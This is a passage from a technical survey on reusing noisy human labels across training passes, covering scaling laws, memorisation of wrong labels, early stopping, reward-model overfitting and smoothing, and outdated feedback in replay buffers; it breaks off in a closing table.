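Lin, Wu and Bartlett (2025) reached a more favourable result in *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse*. In their setting, reuse makes the error fall faster as N grows, so the improvement is larger than a constant or logarithmic factor.

They assume inputs that vary in very many directions, each weaker than the last. The i-th direction has variance i^(−a) and accounts for i^(−b) of what the learner has to predict. SGD learns a direction at a speed proportional to its variance, so after L updates it has learned roughly the first L^(1/a) directions. Call that number k. The directions it hasn't reached leave an error of order k^(1−b), and each direction it has learned adds an error of order σ²/N from the noise in the labels. The total is of order

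k^(1−b) + σ²k/N.

More passes reduce the first term and increase the second. The next table uses a = 2 and b = 1.5, the values in their simulations, with a million labels and σ² = 1. It sets all constants and logarithmic factors to one, so only the pattern in the results is meaningful.

| Passes | Directions learned | Unfinished learning | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.001 | 0.033 |
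| 100 | 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.100 | 0.103 |

After one pass, more of the learner's error comes from what it has not yet learned than from noise in the labels. By 10,000 passes, it is also fitting directions where the signal is so weak that noise outweighs it, and it does worse than after a single pass.

The best number of passes is about N^(a/b − 1), which is 100 here. With that many passes the error falls as N^(−0.33), compared with N^(−0.25) for one pass. Lin and colleagues found exponents close to both values in simulations with 1,000 parameters.

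The two analyses are consistent when the noise is counted by direction, because in both, each learned direction adds an error proportional to σ²/N. Yan and colleagues fix the number of directions at d, and SGD can learn all of them quickly, so this error soon reaches its maximum and extra passes change nothing. In Lin and colleagues' analysis, weak directions remain to be learned, so with extra passes the learner keeps learning more signal and fitting more noise. Reuse can therefore help more in their setting, but too many passes can increase the error.

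Multiple passes help only when a is larger than b, meaning that the weak directions still matter for the prediction. The model also needs enough parameters to represent the extra directions. Lin and colleagues found that a well-tuned single pass already achieves the better rate when a is smaller than b.

The best number of passes is smaller when labels are noisier. In the formula above, the two terms balance when L is about (N/σ²)^(a/b), so noise has the same effect as dividing the number of labels by σ². Our reviewer's errors raise σ² from 1 to 2.78 when clean labels are close to evenly split. A million of the reviewer's labels are then equivalent to 360,000 clean ones, which matches the exchange rate 1/(1 − 2ε)². The best number of passes falls from 100 to about 26.

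Reusing labels reduces the number needed without requiring more computation. At the same values of a and b, Lin and colleagues' formulas imply that a single-pass learner needs about 100 million labels to make the best use of a computing budget of 10^12 (updates times parameters). With the same budget, a learner that rereads its labels reaches the same error, up to logarithmic factors, with about one million. This saves a lot of money on human feedback, where labels cost more than computation.

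### Stored errors and redrawn errors

Judging the same case repeatedly averages out errors that change on each reading. Suppose the reviewer judges each of the same 1,000 cases ten times, with an independent chance of error each time. At an even split, a corrected noisy label has variance 2.78, of which 1 comes from real differences between cases and 1.78 from her mistakes. Averaging ten judgements per case reduces the variance from mistakes to 0.178, and the standard error of the overall average falls from 0.053 to 0.034. More judgements of the same 1,000 cases can't reduce it below 0.032, because they don't reduce the variance between cases.

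Reading one stored judgement ten times does not reduce the 1.78. The difference also appears in the derivation by Yan and colleagues, where part of the error formula comes from multiplying a label's error on one pass by its error on another. When the error is stored, the two factors are identical and their product averages σ², which produces the floor σ²d/(2N). If each pass drew a new independent error, the product would average zero, the floor would disappear, and the expected error would keep falling with more passes, at a rate of about ln(KN)/(KN). Yan and colleagues do not analyse redrawn errors, but this follows from their formula.

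Even when stored labels are reused, SGD picks its examples in a new random order on each pass. Lin and colleagues calculate the error from random sampling separately and find that it vanishes as the learning rate approaches zero, though the noise in the stored labels remains.

Anyone who tests replay with simulated labellers has to decide when to flip the labels. A program that flips each label once and stores the result reproduces the problem developers have with human feedback. If the program instead decides afresh whether to flip a label each time the learner samples it, it simulates a person who judges every case again on every pass, which makes replay look much safer than it is.

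### One pass over clean labels

When labels contain no noise, σ² is zero and so is the error floor. The remaining error comes only from incomplete training, and it can shrink by a constant percentage with each update.

In *The Power of Interpolation*, Ma, Bassily and Belkin (2017) proved this kind of geometric convergence for SGD with a constant learning rate. They assumed that one setting of the weights fits every label exactly, that the loss on each example is smooth and convex, and that the average loss has curvature of at least α in every direction. If β is the greatest curvature of the loss on any single example, the squared distance to the correct weights shrinks on average by a factor of at least 1 − α/β per update. When every label fits exactly, each update moves the weights towards the same solution or leaves them unchanged. Noisy labels pull the weights in conflicting directions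 even once the weights are correct, so a learner with noisy labels has to take smaller steps.

Their theorem concerns the training loss when SGD repeatedly draws examples from a fixed set. Applying it to one pass over fresh cases is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because the proof relies on each example being drawn at random from the collection on which the loss is measured, and fresh cases are drawn at random from the population.

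A worked example shows how much the floor matters. Suppose a linear model has 100 weights, and its inputs vary equally in every direction and have a fixed overall length, so α/β is 1/100. The correct predictions have variance 1 and all weights start at zero, so the initial loss is 0.5. Each clean label reduces the guaranteed loss by 1%. The noisy labels have σ² = 1.

| Noisy labels, after any number of passes | Lowest expected error | Clean labels that guarantee the same error in one pass |
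|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | about 230 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | about 460 |
| 100,000 | 0.0005 | about 690 |

In this setting, adding about 230 clean labels improves accuracy as much as multiplying the number of noisy labels by ten. The number of noisy labels that each clean label can replace therefore grows with the accuracy required.

This advantage depends on labels that the model can fit exactly. The model usually can't fit clean preference labels exactly because they still vary by chance, so removing labelling errors lowers σ² but does not bring it to zero. Labels that approve or reject actions come closer to allowing an exact fit, provided that each action has one correct label and the model can represent the rule that determines it.

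Clean labels also can't make up for missing cases. Yan and colleagues analysed a second kind of data, with no label noise, in which some features are common and others increasingly rare, like words in ordinary text. At first, each pass again helped nearly as much as a fresh dataset. The benefit again reached a ceiling, which grew as a power of N (roughly N^0.28 in one set of simulations). The ceiling exists because a learner can't learn a feature that never appears in its stored data, however many passes it makes.

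### When replayed noisy labels still win

Someone with a large store of noisy labels may have only a few clean ones as an alternative. By the exchange rate for averages, our reviewer's 1,000 labels give a better estimate than 100 clean ones but a worse estimate than 500. Replaying the noisy labels doesn't change that comparison for a learner that computes averages exactly.

Replay can change the result for a learner that is still far from convergence. Suppose the trainer can choose between a million noisy labels, read repeatedly, and a million clean labels, read once. The clean labels record nearly even preferences, so their variance is about 1, compared with 2.78 for the noisy ones. If the learning rate is constant and each pass helps nearly as much as a fresh dataset would, three passes over the noisy labels roughly match one pass over the clean ones, and four passes do better. If ε is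 5%, the noisy labels have a variance of 1.23, and two passes are enough.

Extra passes can offset only so much noise, because the benefit of reuse has a ceiling. When inputs vary equally in every direction, the ceiling for a million labels is 3.5. Unlimited passes over noisy labels can then beat one clean pass only if 1/(1 − 2ε)² is below 3.5, which means an error rate below about 23%. With 1,000 labels, the limit is about 12%. The error rate limit is higher when inputs vary more in some directions than others, because a single pass leaves more to learn.

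These comparisons follow from the formulas of Yan and colleagues, so they also assume a linear model and independent errors. They put clean labels at a disadvantage, because a trainer who can reuse noisy labels can usually reuse clean ones too, and a decaying learning rate would let the model learn more from a single pass over the clean labels. If both models train until they stop improving, noisy labels again give the better result only if there are more of them than clean labels.

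Replaying noisy labels is most useful when there are many of them, when few are wrong, or when the learner still has plenty to learn. It helps least when the learner already fits its labels. Replay can also harm flexible neural networks, which can memorise individual wrong labels.

### Repetition in language-model pretraining

The largest experiments on repeated data come from pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in large collections of text. An influential formula comes from Muennighoff and colleagues (2023). As Yan and colleagues report it, K passes are worth

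1 + R(1 − e^(−(K − 1)/R))

fresh datasets, where R is a fitted constant of about 15.4. Four passes are then worth 3.7 fresh datasets, ten are worth 7.8, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.4. Many developers took from this work the rule of thumb that text can be repeated about four times with little loss.

The formula gives the same answer for every dataset size. To test this, Yan and colleagues trained a model with about 300 million parameters on five datasets of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens, making 100 passes over each, and compared the results with a single pass over 200 billion tokens. Repeated text was almost as good as fresh text for roughly the first five passes. At a billion tokens, K passes became worth less than three-quarters of K fresh datasets after about five passes, and larger datasets could be repeated more times before reaching that point. The dependence on dataset size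 was stronger when they reduced the learning rate at the end of training. The five datasets span a factor of ten in size, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for any particular formula.

Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, report preliminary evidence that a model can benefit from far more repetition. They trained 100-million-parameter models on 0.8 billion tokens of mathematical problems and solutions, mixed with varying amounts of general web text, and tested them on mathematics questions. Accuracy peaked after about 30 passes when each pass included 0.05 billion tokens of web text, after about 125 passes with 0.15 billion, and after about 175 with 0.8 billion. Adding more web text made little further difference.

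Zuo and colleagues attribute this mainly to spacing. In a separate test, a model had largely forgotten a piece of text after training on another one to five billion tokens, and they argue that repeating a text helps most once the model has begun to forget it. But adding web text changes the variety of the data as well as the spacing. Even the smallest addition, about 6% of the total, gave much better results than training on mathematics alone, and Zuo and colleagues say spacing cannot explain that gain.

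Zuo and colleagues' figures are consistent with those of Yan and colleagues, because Zuo and colleagues measured where accuracy begins to fall, and a model can keep improving long after each new pass has become worth less than fresh text. By their summary, results from larger projects fall between the two sets of figures. Microsoft's Phi-4 gained from up to 12 passes over synthetic text, OLMo-3's developers limited repetition to between four and seven passes, and SmolLM2 stopped improving early when its mathematics data was repeated for around ten passes.

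All these experiments concern text rather than human verdicts. Text has no known error rate, and each document contains many tokens to predict, whereas an approval contains at most one bit. The InstructGPT team could also make far fewer passes over preference labels than over written demonstrations, which is another reason not to apply the numbers for text to approvals. Four passes may work for web pages but be too many for stored approvals.

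## How neural networks memorise wrong labels

Extra passes over noisy labels can make a neural network worse, whereas in a linear model with far fewer weights than labels they eventually just stop helping. A neural network usually has enough parameters to fit every stored label, including the wrong ones. It first learns the pattern that most labels share, and for a while it predicts the correct label even for cases whose recorded label is wrong. With more passes it memorises the errors, and its accuracy on new cases falls.

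Arpit and colleagues described both phases in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017). Liu, Razavian and colleagues proved in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) that even a linear model goes through the same two phases if it has nearly as many weights as labels.

### Why the common pattern comes first

The reviewer in the earlier example made 200 mistakes in 1,000 verdicts. Suppose a model judges each action with two weights. A shared weight captures the general difference between good and bad actions, and a private weight affects only that action. Their sum is the model's log-odds of the correct verdict.

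Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the recorded verdict. If p is the model's probability of the correct verdict, a correct label raises both weights in proportion to 1 − p, and a wrong label lowers both in proportion to p.

| | At the start, p = 0.5 | Pattern learned, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Change from one correct label | +0.5 | +0.2 |
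| Change from one wrong label | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Total change to the shared weight | 800 × 0.5 − 200 × 0.5 = +300 | 800 × 0.2 − 200 × 0.8 = 0 |
| Change to the private weight of a mislabelled action | −0.5 | −0.8 |

At the start, the 800 correct labels move the shared weight in the same direction and the 200 wrong labels cancel a quarter of their effect, so the shared weight changes 600 times as fast as any private weight. It levels off when p reaches 0.8. By then the model favours the correct verdict for all 1,000 actions, including the 200 that the reviewer got wrong.

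After that, most of the change happens in the private weights. A wrong label now moves its private weight four times as fast as a correct label, because the model's predictions already largely match the correct labels. Once the private weight of a mislabelled action outweighs the shared weight, the model reproduces the reviewer's mistake.

Memorisation is harmless in this example because a private weight never affects a new action. Real networks have no private weights. To fit a wrong label, a network changes parameters that also affect its predictions for similar cases, so the mistake spreads to them.

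Liu and colleagues' proof concerns two clouds of points whose labels flip independently at a fixed rate ε. It holds in the limit of many labels and dimensions, with the number of dimensions between 1 − ε and 1 times the number of labels (between 800 and 1,000 for our reviewer). If the clouds are tight enough, the early training steps move the classifier towards the correct boundary, and it becomes more accurate even on the mislabelled points. Meanwhile, the correct labels contribute less and less to each step, and the wrong labels contribute more. The classifier eventually fits every wrong label using directions at right angles to the one that separates the clouds.

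Bae, Song and Jeong (2024), in *Stochastic Resetting Mitigates Latent Gradient Bias of SGD from Label Noise*, observed the same shift in neural networks by calculating the gradients from correct and wrong labels separately. The two gradients were nearly perpendicular, and the one from the wrong labels increasingly dominated after the early phase. An earlier analysis found a different angle, but also found that the influence of the wrong labels grows.

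### Two hundred passes over mislabelled digits

Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) followed the two phases pass by pass in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*. They trained a small network (two hidden layers, about 670,000 parameters) on the 60,000 MNIST training images. Before training, they replaced a fixed share of the labels with random wrong digits, and they kept these errors for all 200 passes. They therefore knew the error rate, and whether a label was wrong did not depend on the image. Each figure in the table is an average over ten runs with different random seeds.

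| Error rate | Best test accuracy | Pass with the best accuracy | Pass by which the network had memorised 10% / 50% / 90% of the errors | Test accuracy after 200 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | 109.1 | – | 98.5% |
| 20% | 97.3% | 5.6 | 11.0 / 18.2 / 44.2 | 85.5% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 4.9 | 12.0 / 20.1 / 44.5 | 65.9% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 4.1 | 11.8 / 20.9 / 49.8 | 43.0% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3.1 | 10.3 / 23.2 / 71.8 | 20.0% |

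With noisy labels, accuracy on new digits peaked between the third and sixth passes. The networks began memorising the wrong labels around the tenth to twelfth pass, and by the end they had memorised 96% to 98% of them. With clean labels, 200 passes barely reduced accuracy.

After five passes, the networks had memorised at most 3% of the wrong labels. When 20% of the labels were wrong, the networks predicted the true digit for 96% of the mislabelled images. When 80% were wrong, they still did so for 83%, because the correct digit remained the most common label.

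The final accuracies are close to the labels' own accuracies of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%. A learner can become more accurate than its labellers by averaging over many labels, but 200 training passes removed most or all of that advantage.

To check that the networks were memorising particular labels, and had not found some pattern in the errors, Baygorrea and Gomes measured how closely the predictions followed the recorded labels among images of the same true digit. Their measure is

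I(prediction; recorded label | true digit) / H(recorded label | true digit),

where I is mutual information and H is entropy. It is 0 if the predictions carry no information about the errors and 1 if they determine them completely. After 200 passes it was 0.86 to 0.94 on the training images. On test images that had received new random errors it was at most about 0.03, which is roughly what chance produces in a sample of that size.

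Two further experiments show that networks learn whatever the labels have in common, including consistent errors. When every label was wrong, test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because the network had learned to avoid the true digit. When Baygorrea and Gomes instead mislabelled 40% of the images by always using the next digit up, the network made that mistake on about 19% of the images after a single pass, whether or not the image was mislabelled.

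Changing the training method or replacing the digits with pictures of clothing made little difference. With random errors, accuracy after 200 passes was still 36 to 40 points below its peak, averaged over the four error rates. But all these runs used the same small network, and larger models may begin to memorise after a different number of passes.

### Stopping before memorisation

Early stopping ends training near the model's peak performance, or returns to a copy saved at that point. The trainer has to find the peak without knowing which labels are wrong. Watching the training loss does not help, because it keeps falling while the network memorises the wrong labels.

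Noisy held-out labels still show when accuracy peaks, provided that their errors are random. If there are ten classes and each wrong label is equally likely, a 10-point rise in true accuracy raises agreement with the noisy labels by 7.8 points when 20% of them are wrong, and by 1.1 points when 80% are wrong. Baygorrea and Gomes compared several stopping rules by how much accuracy each lost relative to the best training pass.

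| When training stops | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 60% wrong | 80% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 200 passes | 12.0 | 30.8 | 52.0 | 66.3 |
| When the training loss levels off | 12.1 | 28.9 | 50.2 | 65.1 |
| At the best agreement with 500 noisy held-out labels | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| At the best agreement with 5,000 noisy held-out labels | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Label Wave | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

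Label Wave (Yuan and colleagues, 2024) decides when to stop training without using held-out labels. It tracks the share of training cases whose predicted class changes from one pass to the next. This share falls while the network learns the common pattern and rises again during memorisation, so the method stops training at the first low point. The results here slightly overstate its performance, because Baygorrea and Gomes used clean labels to choose among its settings. Another setting lost 3 points at the highest error rate.

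A signal that works at low error rates can fail at higher ones. Baygorrea and Gomes also tested their own rule, based on the shape of the network's predicted probabilities. It lost less than half a point at error rates of 20% and 40%, but 31 points at 60% and 60 points at 80%.

A trainer can use any of these rules without knowing ε. But if the held-out labels contain the same systematic mistakes as the training labels, a model scores higher for reproducing them. A trainer should also keep all the comparisons from one ranking together, in either the training set or the held-out set, because they share a labeller and a request.

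### Training on without memorising

Early stopping also ends learning from the correct labels that the network has not yet fitted. Liu and colleagues' alternative, early-learning regularisation, uses the network's early predictions to hold it back from the errors while training continues. For each case, the training program keeps a running average t of the predicted probabilities p, updated as

new t = β × old t + (1 − β) × p,

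where β is a number between 0 and 1. It then adds λ log(1 − ⟨p, t⟩) to the loss for that case. Here ⟨p, t⟩ multiplies the current and average probabilities for each class and sums the results, and λ sets the strength of the term. The added term is lower when the current prediction agrees with the earlier ones.

For example, suppose there are two possible labels, and the model's current probability for the correct one and its running average are both 0.9. Under ordinary training, a correct label would move the model towards the correct answer by 0.1, and a wrong label would move it away by 0.9. The added term moves it towards the correct answer by 0.4λ in both cases. With λ = 2.25, the effect of a correct label rises to 1.0 and the effect of a wrong one falls to zero.

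Liu and colleagues replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels on the photographs in CIFAR-10 with random ones. Some random labels are correct by chance, so the true error rates were about 18% to 72%. Regularisation raised test accuracy from 87% to 91% when 20% of the labels were replaced, and from 54% to 74% when 80% were. The gain was smaller, from 69.1% to 72.9%, on Clothing1M, a million photographs from shopping sites whose labels come from the surrounding text. An estimated 38.5% of those labels are wrong. These errors probably depend on what is in the picture, so the early predictions probably already include some of them.

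The method can be used without knowing the error rate or having a set of clean training labels, but it needs storage for the running averages and a validation set for choosing λ and β. It also depends on the early predictions being mostly right. If the network's early prediction for an unusual case is wrong, the added term reinforces that prediction, even when the recorded label is correct.

Bae and colleagues also use the early phase, but at each update their method has a small chance of resetting all the network's weights to an earlier checkpoint. This stops the network from drifting far towards the wrong labels, and they found that it helped more as the share of wrong labels rose. Their method also needs a validation set.

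### A reward model that goes wrong without labelling errors

Many developers, including Anthropic's researchers, have trained reward models for only one pass over the data because the loss on held-out comparisons tends to rise after that. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) showed in *Iterative Data Smoothing* that this rise can occur even if the labellers make no mistakes.

In their example, response A has a true reward of 1, and responses B and C each have a true reward of 0. People compare A with B 1,000 times but A with C only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A wins each comparison with probability 73%, so the single comparison with C has a 27% chance of favouring C.

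The 1,000 comparisons of A and B are enough to estimate the gap between them. If A wins 731, the best-fitting gap is ln(731/269), or 1.0, which is correct. We can't estimate the gap between A and C from their single comparison, because the fit keeps improving as the gap in the winner's favour grows. The table shows what happens if C wins.

| Estimated reward of A minus that of C | Loss on the one stored comparison | Expected loss on new comparisons of A and C |
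|---|---|---|
| 1 (the true gap) | 1.31 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| −5 | 0.007 | 3.66 |
| −10 | 0.00005 | 7.31 |

As the reward model fits the stored comparison more closely, its predictions for new comparisons get worse. With unlimited training, the estimated gap goes to minus infinity, and a policy trained to maximise the estimated reward chooses C, which is worth nothing. If A wins the single comparison, the gap goes to plus infinity instead. The policy then makes the right choice, but the reward model is still far too confident. At a gap of +10, the loss on new comparisons is 2.69.

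The wrong outcome in this example requires only random preferences and too few comparisons of one pair, and labelling errors would make it more likely. More data helps only if it includes more comparisons of that pair. Zhu and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true rewards when each pair's share of the comparisons stays fixed as the total grows. If the rare pair is compared only about once however large the dataset is, the chance of a wrong and unbounded estimate stays at 9% or more.

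A short training run limits the damage. Zhu and colleagues show that after one gradient step from equal scores, each response's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. If C wins its only comparison, this difference is 461 for A, 1 for C and −462 for B, so A is still clearly ahead. The proof covers one step over the whole dataset, while one pass in small batches takes many steps, so it only partly explains why one pass works. But it shows why stopping early favours responses supported by many comparisons.

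### Iterative data smoothing

A single step leaves the estimated rewards far from their true values. Zhu and colleagues wanted to train for longer without the extreme scores, so their method, iterative data smoothing, changes the labels during training:

1. Record each comparison as y = 1 if the first response won and y = 0 if it lost.
2. Train the reward model for one pass on the current values of y.
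3. Calculate the model's probability q that the first response wins each comparison.
4. Replace each y with (1 − β)y + βq.
5. Return to step 2 until the model stops improving.

For pairs with many comparisons, the reward model learns the correct gap before the labels change much. For rare pairs, the labels move towards one half before the model has learned much from them, so the estimated gap stays small. In theory, the two speeds have to be far apart, and β has to be small enough that the labels of common pairs barely move during training.

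In their experiments with language models, Zhu and colleagues set β to 0.7, so the original label keeps 30% of its weight after one pass, 9% after two and less than 3% after three. From the third or fourth pass onwards, the model is learning almost entirely from its own earlier predictions. Zhu and colleagues prove that the process settles only where all rewards are equal, so if it ran forever it would lose the preferences altogether. A second version of the method can settle at the true rewards, but it overfitted and performed worse in preliminary tests. The original version still has to be stopped in time. After each pass, the program restored the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss.

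Zhu and colleagues used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, but sampled the preferences from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, using the Bradley-Terry formula. They added no labelling errors, so the labels had only the randomness that clean preferences have. They then trained reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. Under ordinary training, the held-out loss began to rise after one or two passes through the data, while with smoothing it kept falling until training converged. When they used each reward model to train a small language model, the language model's true reward began to fall within a few thousand steps with the ordinary reward models, but kept rising with the smoothed ones.

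Smoothing does not require a known error rate, but it moves every label that conflicts with the model's predictions towards those predictions. It does this whether the label is a careless mistake, a random preference or a correct judgement about an unusual response.

### Reward models trained for several passes

A reward model's held-out loss can rise without its ranking of responses becoming less accurate. In the example where A wins the single comparison, the loss grows without limit although the ranking stays correct. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues found that on a dataset of summaries, test accuracy under ordinary training did not fall much after the first pass, whereas it had on the helpfulness and harmlessness data. The policies trained on those reward models were still clearly worse than the policies trained with smoothing. Policy training uses the size of the scores as well as their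 order, so overconfidence can affect the policy even when the ranking is right.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained reward models for five passes over the data. They had a language model answer 46,000 instructions twice each and used a larger reward model in place of human judges. They made one version of the dataset without label noise and another with 25% of the labels reversed. The trained reward models reached 60% to 75% accuracy on validation data, so they were still better than chance after five passes.

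The 25% error rate is probably higher than the error rate in the human data it is meant to imitate. Coste and colleagues chose it because disagreement rates among human annotators are often about 25%. But if two annotators err independently and all their disagreements come from errors, a 25% disagreement rate implies that each is wrong only about 15% of the time.

When a policy optimised the score of just one of their reward models too strongly, however, the true quality of its answers began to fall. To counter this, they trained five reward models on the same labels with different random seeds, then judged each answer by its lowest score or by its average score minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. Both methods prevented the decline when the policy picked the best of up to 12,500 answers. The ensembles improved the final result by up to about 30% without label noise and up to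 about 75% with it. A plain average of the five scores did not prevent the decline when labels were noisy.

The five models disagreed much more when trained on noisy labels, which suggests that part of what they learned from the errors depended on the random seed. An ensemble can detect that part, but not a mistake that all five models learned in the same way, which is a risk because they all trained on the same wrong labels. The main experiments always used five passes, so they can't show whether one pass would have produced better reward models.

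In a more extreme exception to the one-pass rule, Ibarz and colleagues trained Atari reward models on each human label thousands of times, yet wrong labels did serious damage in only one game. Unlike the models in the language-model experiments, those models also kept receiving new labels on the agent's latest behaviour. The safe number of passes therefore varies with the model, the coverage of the labels and how the policy will use the scores. A trainer can measure it by setting aside some comparisons and testing the reward model on them after each pass, and preferably also checking the quality of the resulting policy.

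## Replaying feedback given to earlier versions of the learner

A label that was correct when a person gave it can be wrong by the time the learner reuses it. People often judge an agent's action by comparing it with the agent's usual behaviour, which changes during training. Replaying old approvals may therefore reward behaviour that the same person would now reject. More careful labelling would not prevent this, because the labels were correct when they were given.

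### From a verdict to an update

Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, trained agents to play the Atari game Bowling from live human feedback. A person watches the agent play and scores its behaviour as good or bad. The program handles each score as follows:

1. It pairs the score with every action the agent took between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier, since people need time to react.
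2. It updates the agent at once on those actions, and stores them in a replay buffer with the score and the situations in which they occurred.
3. After every ten steps of play, it draws a random batch from the buffer and updates the agent again.

People gave a score about once every 25 steps, so 100 steps led to about four updates from new scores and ten from stored ones. A 15-minute session produced roughly 1,000 scores, and the program stored them all.

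In Deep TAMER, a neural network H predicts the score that a person would give to action a in situation s. Training reduces the squared error (H(s, a) − h)², where h is the score the person gave, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted score. Nine people trained agents this way, and six of the agents played better than their trainers. TAMER, an older method that learns only once from each action, failed to learn the game in the same time. But TAMER also lacked the neural network, and Warnell and colleagues think this is probably why it failed, so the comparison doesn't show how much replay helped.

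The pairing rule also adds errors. At roughly 20 steps a second, it attaches each score to about 76 actions, many of which probably did not affect the score. These errors are not independent, because all 76 labels come from the same score.

Deep COACH gives the verdict a different meaning. It builds on *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), which found in experiments that people's feedback depends on the agent's current policy. For example, people give less praise for good behaviour once the agent has settled into it. The method therefore treats a verdict as an estimate of the advantage,

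A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy. V(s) is the total reward it can expect if it follows its policy from s onward. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is positive when action a is better than the policy's average choice in s.

Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, combined this idea with neural networks and a replay buffer. Each buffer entry is a window of up to ten steps that ends with a trainer's label of +1 or −1. The label has full weight for the last action in the window, 35% for the one before and 12% for the one before that. The program draws 16 windows at every step, even if the trainer has given no new feedback. On one task the agent took 500 steps and its trainers gave fewer than 100 labels, so the program drew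 each label roughly 80 times or more on average.

D-COACH stores corrections. The teacher indicates a direction, such as "further right", and the program makes a target by moving the agent's action one step in that direction. It then trains the policy to reduce the squared distance between the policy's action and the target. *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019) explains that the program applies each new correction immediately, so that the teacher sees an effect, and then trains on a batch of stored ones.

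### How correct feedback goes out of date

Suppose an agent answers bug reports in one of three ways, which are worth 0, 5 and 10 points to the reviewer. She approves a response if it is worth more than the agent's average and rejects it if it is worth less. In this example, she makes no errors.

| Response | Value | Probability early in training | Probability later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the report | 0 | 80% | 5% |
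| Patches the symptom | 5 | 15% | 15% |
| Fixes the cause | 10 | 5% | 80% |
| Average value | | 1.25 | 8.75 |
| Advantage of patching | | +3.75 | −3.75 |

Early in training, patching a symptom is better than what the agent usually does, so the trainer approves it. Once the agent usually fixes the cause, patching is worse than the agent's average behavior, and the trainer would reject it. The buffer still holds the early approvals, and replaying them makes patching more likely.

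An approval also moves the policy further when the policy rarely chooses the approved action. If the policy keeps a separate score for each action and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax, replaying one approval of patching narrows the gap between the scores for fixing and patching by 1.65 units, while replaying one approval of fixing widens it by only 0.35. The agent therefore needs almost five replays of a current approval of fixing to undo one replay of an outdated approval of patching.

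Deep COACH adjusts for changes in the policy by multiplying each update by the current policy's probability of the action, divided by the probability when the agent took it. For patching, both probabilities are 15%, so the ratio is 1 and the outdated approval keeps its full weight. The ratio corrects for changes in how often the agent would choose an action, but the trainer's verdict on the action can reverse without any such change. The theory behind the ratio also requires the agent to sample its actions from the policy. Arumugam and colleagues' agent always took the most probable action instead, because trainers found random behaviour hard to judge.

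Deep TAMER assumes that people score actions by a fixed rule, in which case a stored score never goes out of date. If they judge like our reviewer, ten early approvals of patching and ten later rejections average to zero. The agent will still fix the cause as long as it predicts a higher score for fixing than for patching, but its prediction for patching no longer matches the reviewer's current opinion.

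Corrections can go out of date even faster. Suppose a robot should steer 30° to the right but drives straight ahead. The teacher signals "right", and the program stores a target of 10°. As the robot improves, two more corrections add targets of 20° and 30°. A policy that fits all three equally will steer at their average, 20°, even though every correction was in the correct direction.

Arumugam and colleagues trained agents in Minecraft to walk clockwise around the edge of a room. Late in training, the Deep COACH agent sometimes left the route it had already learned and cut across the middle, which they attribute to a few updates from the replay buffer. It almost always recovered after further updates, while some Deep TAMER agents never did. Outdated feedback may have caused these lapses, but ordinary forgetting in neural networks could also explain them. The evidence is also thin, since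 each method had three runs and the trainers were two of the paper's authors.

### Short buffers, weights and recomputed rewards

D-COACH deals with outdated corrections by keeping only recent ones in its replay buffer. Its original paper, *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* (2018), compared agents with and without the buffer. Agents with the buffer learned faster, needed less feedback and did better even when many of the corrections were wrong. So replay can help with noisy feedback, at least when the feedback is recent.

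However, a short buffer makes D-COACH overfit to recent behaviour and learn less efficiently, according to *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025), a later paper on learning from corrections. It also limits how far random errors can average out. If the buffer holds only our reviewer's latest 200 verdicts, and she is again wrong one time in five, its contents are worth about 72 clean labels, however many verdicts she has given in total.

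A program can instead keep every label and give older ones less weight. If each label's weight falls by 1% whenever a new one arrives, an estimate from the stored labels is never more precise than one from about 200 equally weighted labels, however many are stored. This method therefore loses about as much precision as the short buffer does.

*Uncertainty-Based Dynamic Weighted Experience Replay for Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tian, Kang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses weights to reduce the influence of the agent's own uncertain actions during replay. A person takes over when the agent is uncertain. The agent landed a simulated spacecraft in 85% of attempts, compared with 74% for another method that uses human guidance. But the weights don't depend on the feedback's age, and the method assumes that the person always acts optimally, so it doesn't address outdated or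 wrong labels.

The program can keep using old experience if it recomputes the training signal. *From Action Labels to Sets* describes BD-COACH, a variant of D-COACH that trains a second model to predict the teacher's correction from the situation and the action. When the program draws an old situation, it can use this model to predict how the teacher would correct the action the policy would take now. In the steering example, if the robot now steers at 25°, the model predicts a correction to 25°, and the robot is no longer trained toward the old target of 10°.

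*PEBBLE* (2021) trains an agent on stored experience, using rewards from a model learned from people's comparisons. When new comparisons change the reward model, PEBBLE relabels the stored experience so that the agent doesn't train on outdated rewards. Ibarz and colleagues get the same benefit by recomputing a stored move's reward each time they sample it. Neither method changes the human labels, so if the reward model has learned a labeller's mistake, recomputing the rewards applies that mistake to all the old experience.

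The methods differ in what they store and how it goes out of date.

| Method | What the human feedback becomes | When it goes out of date | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
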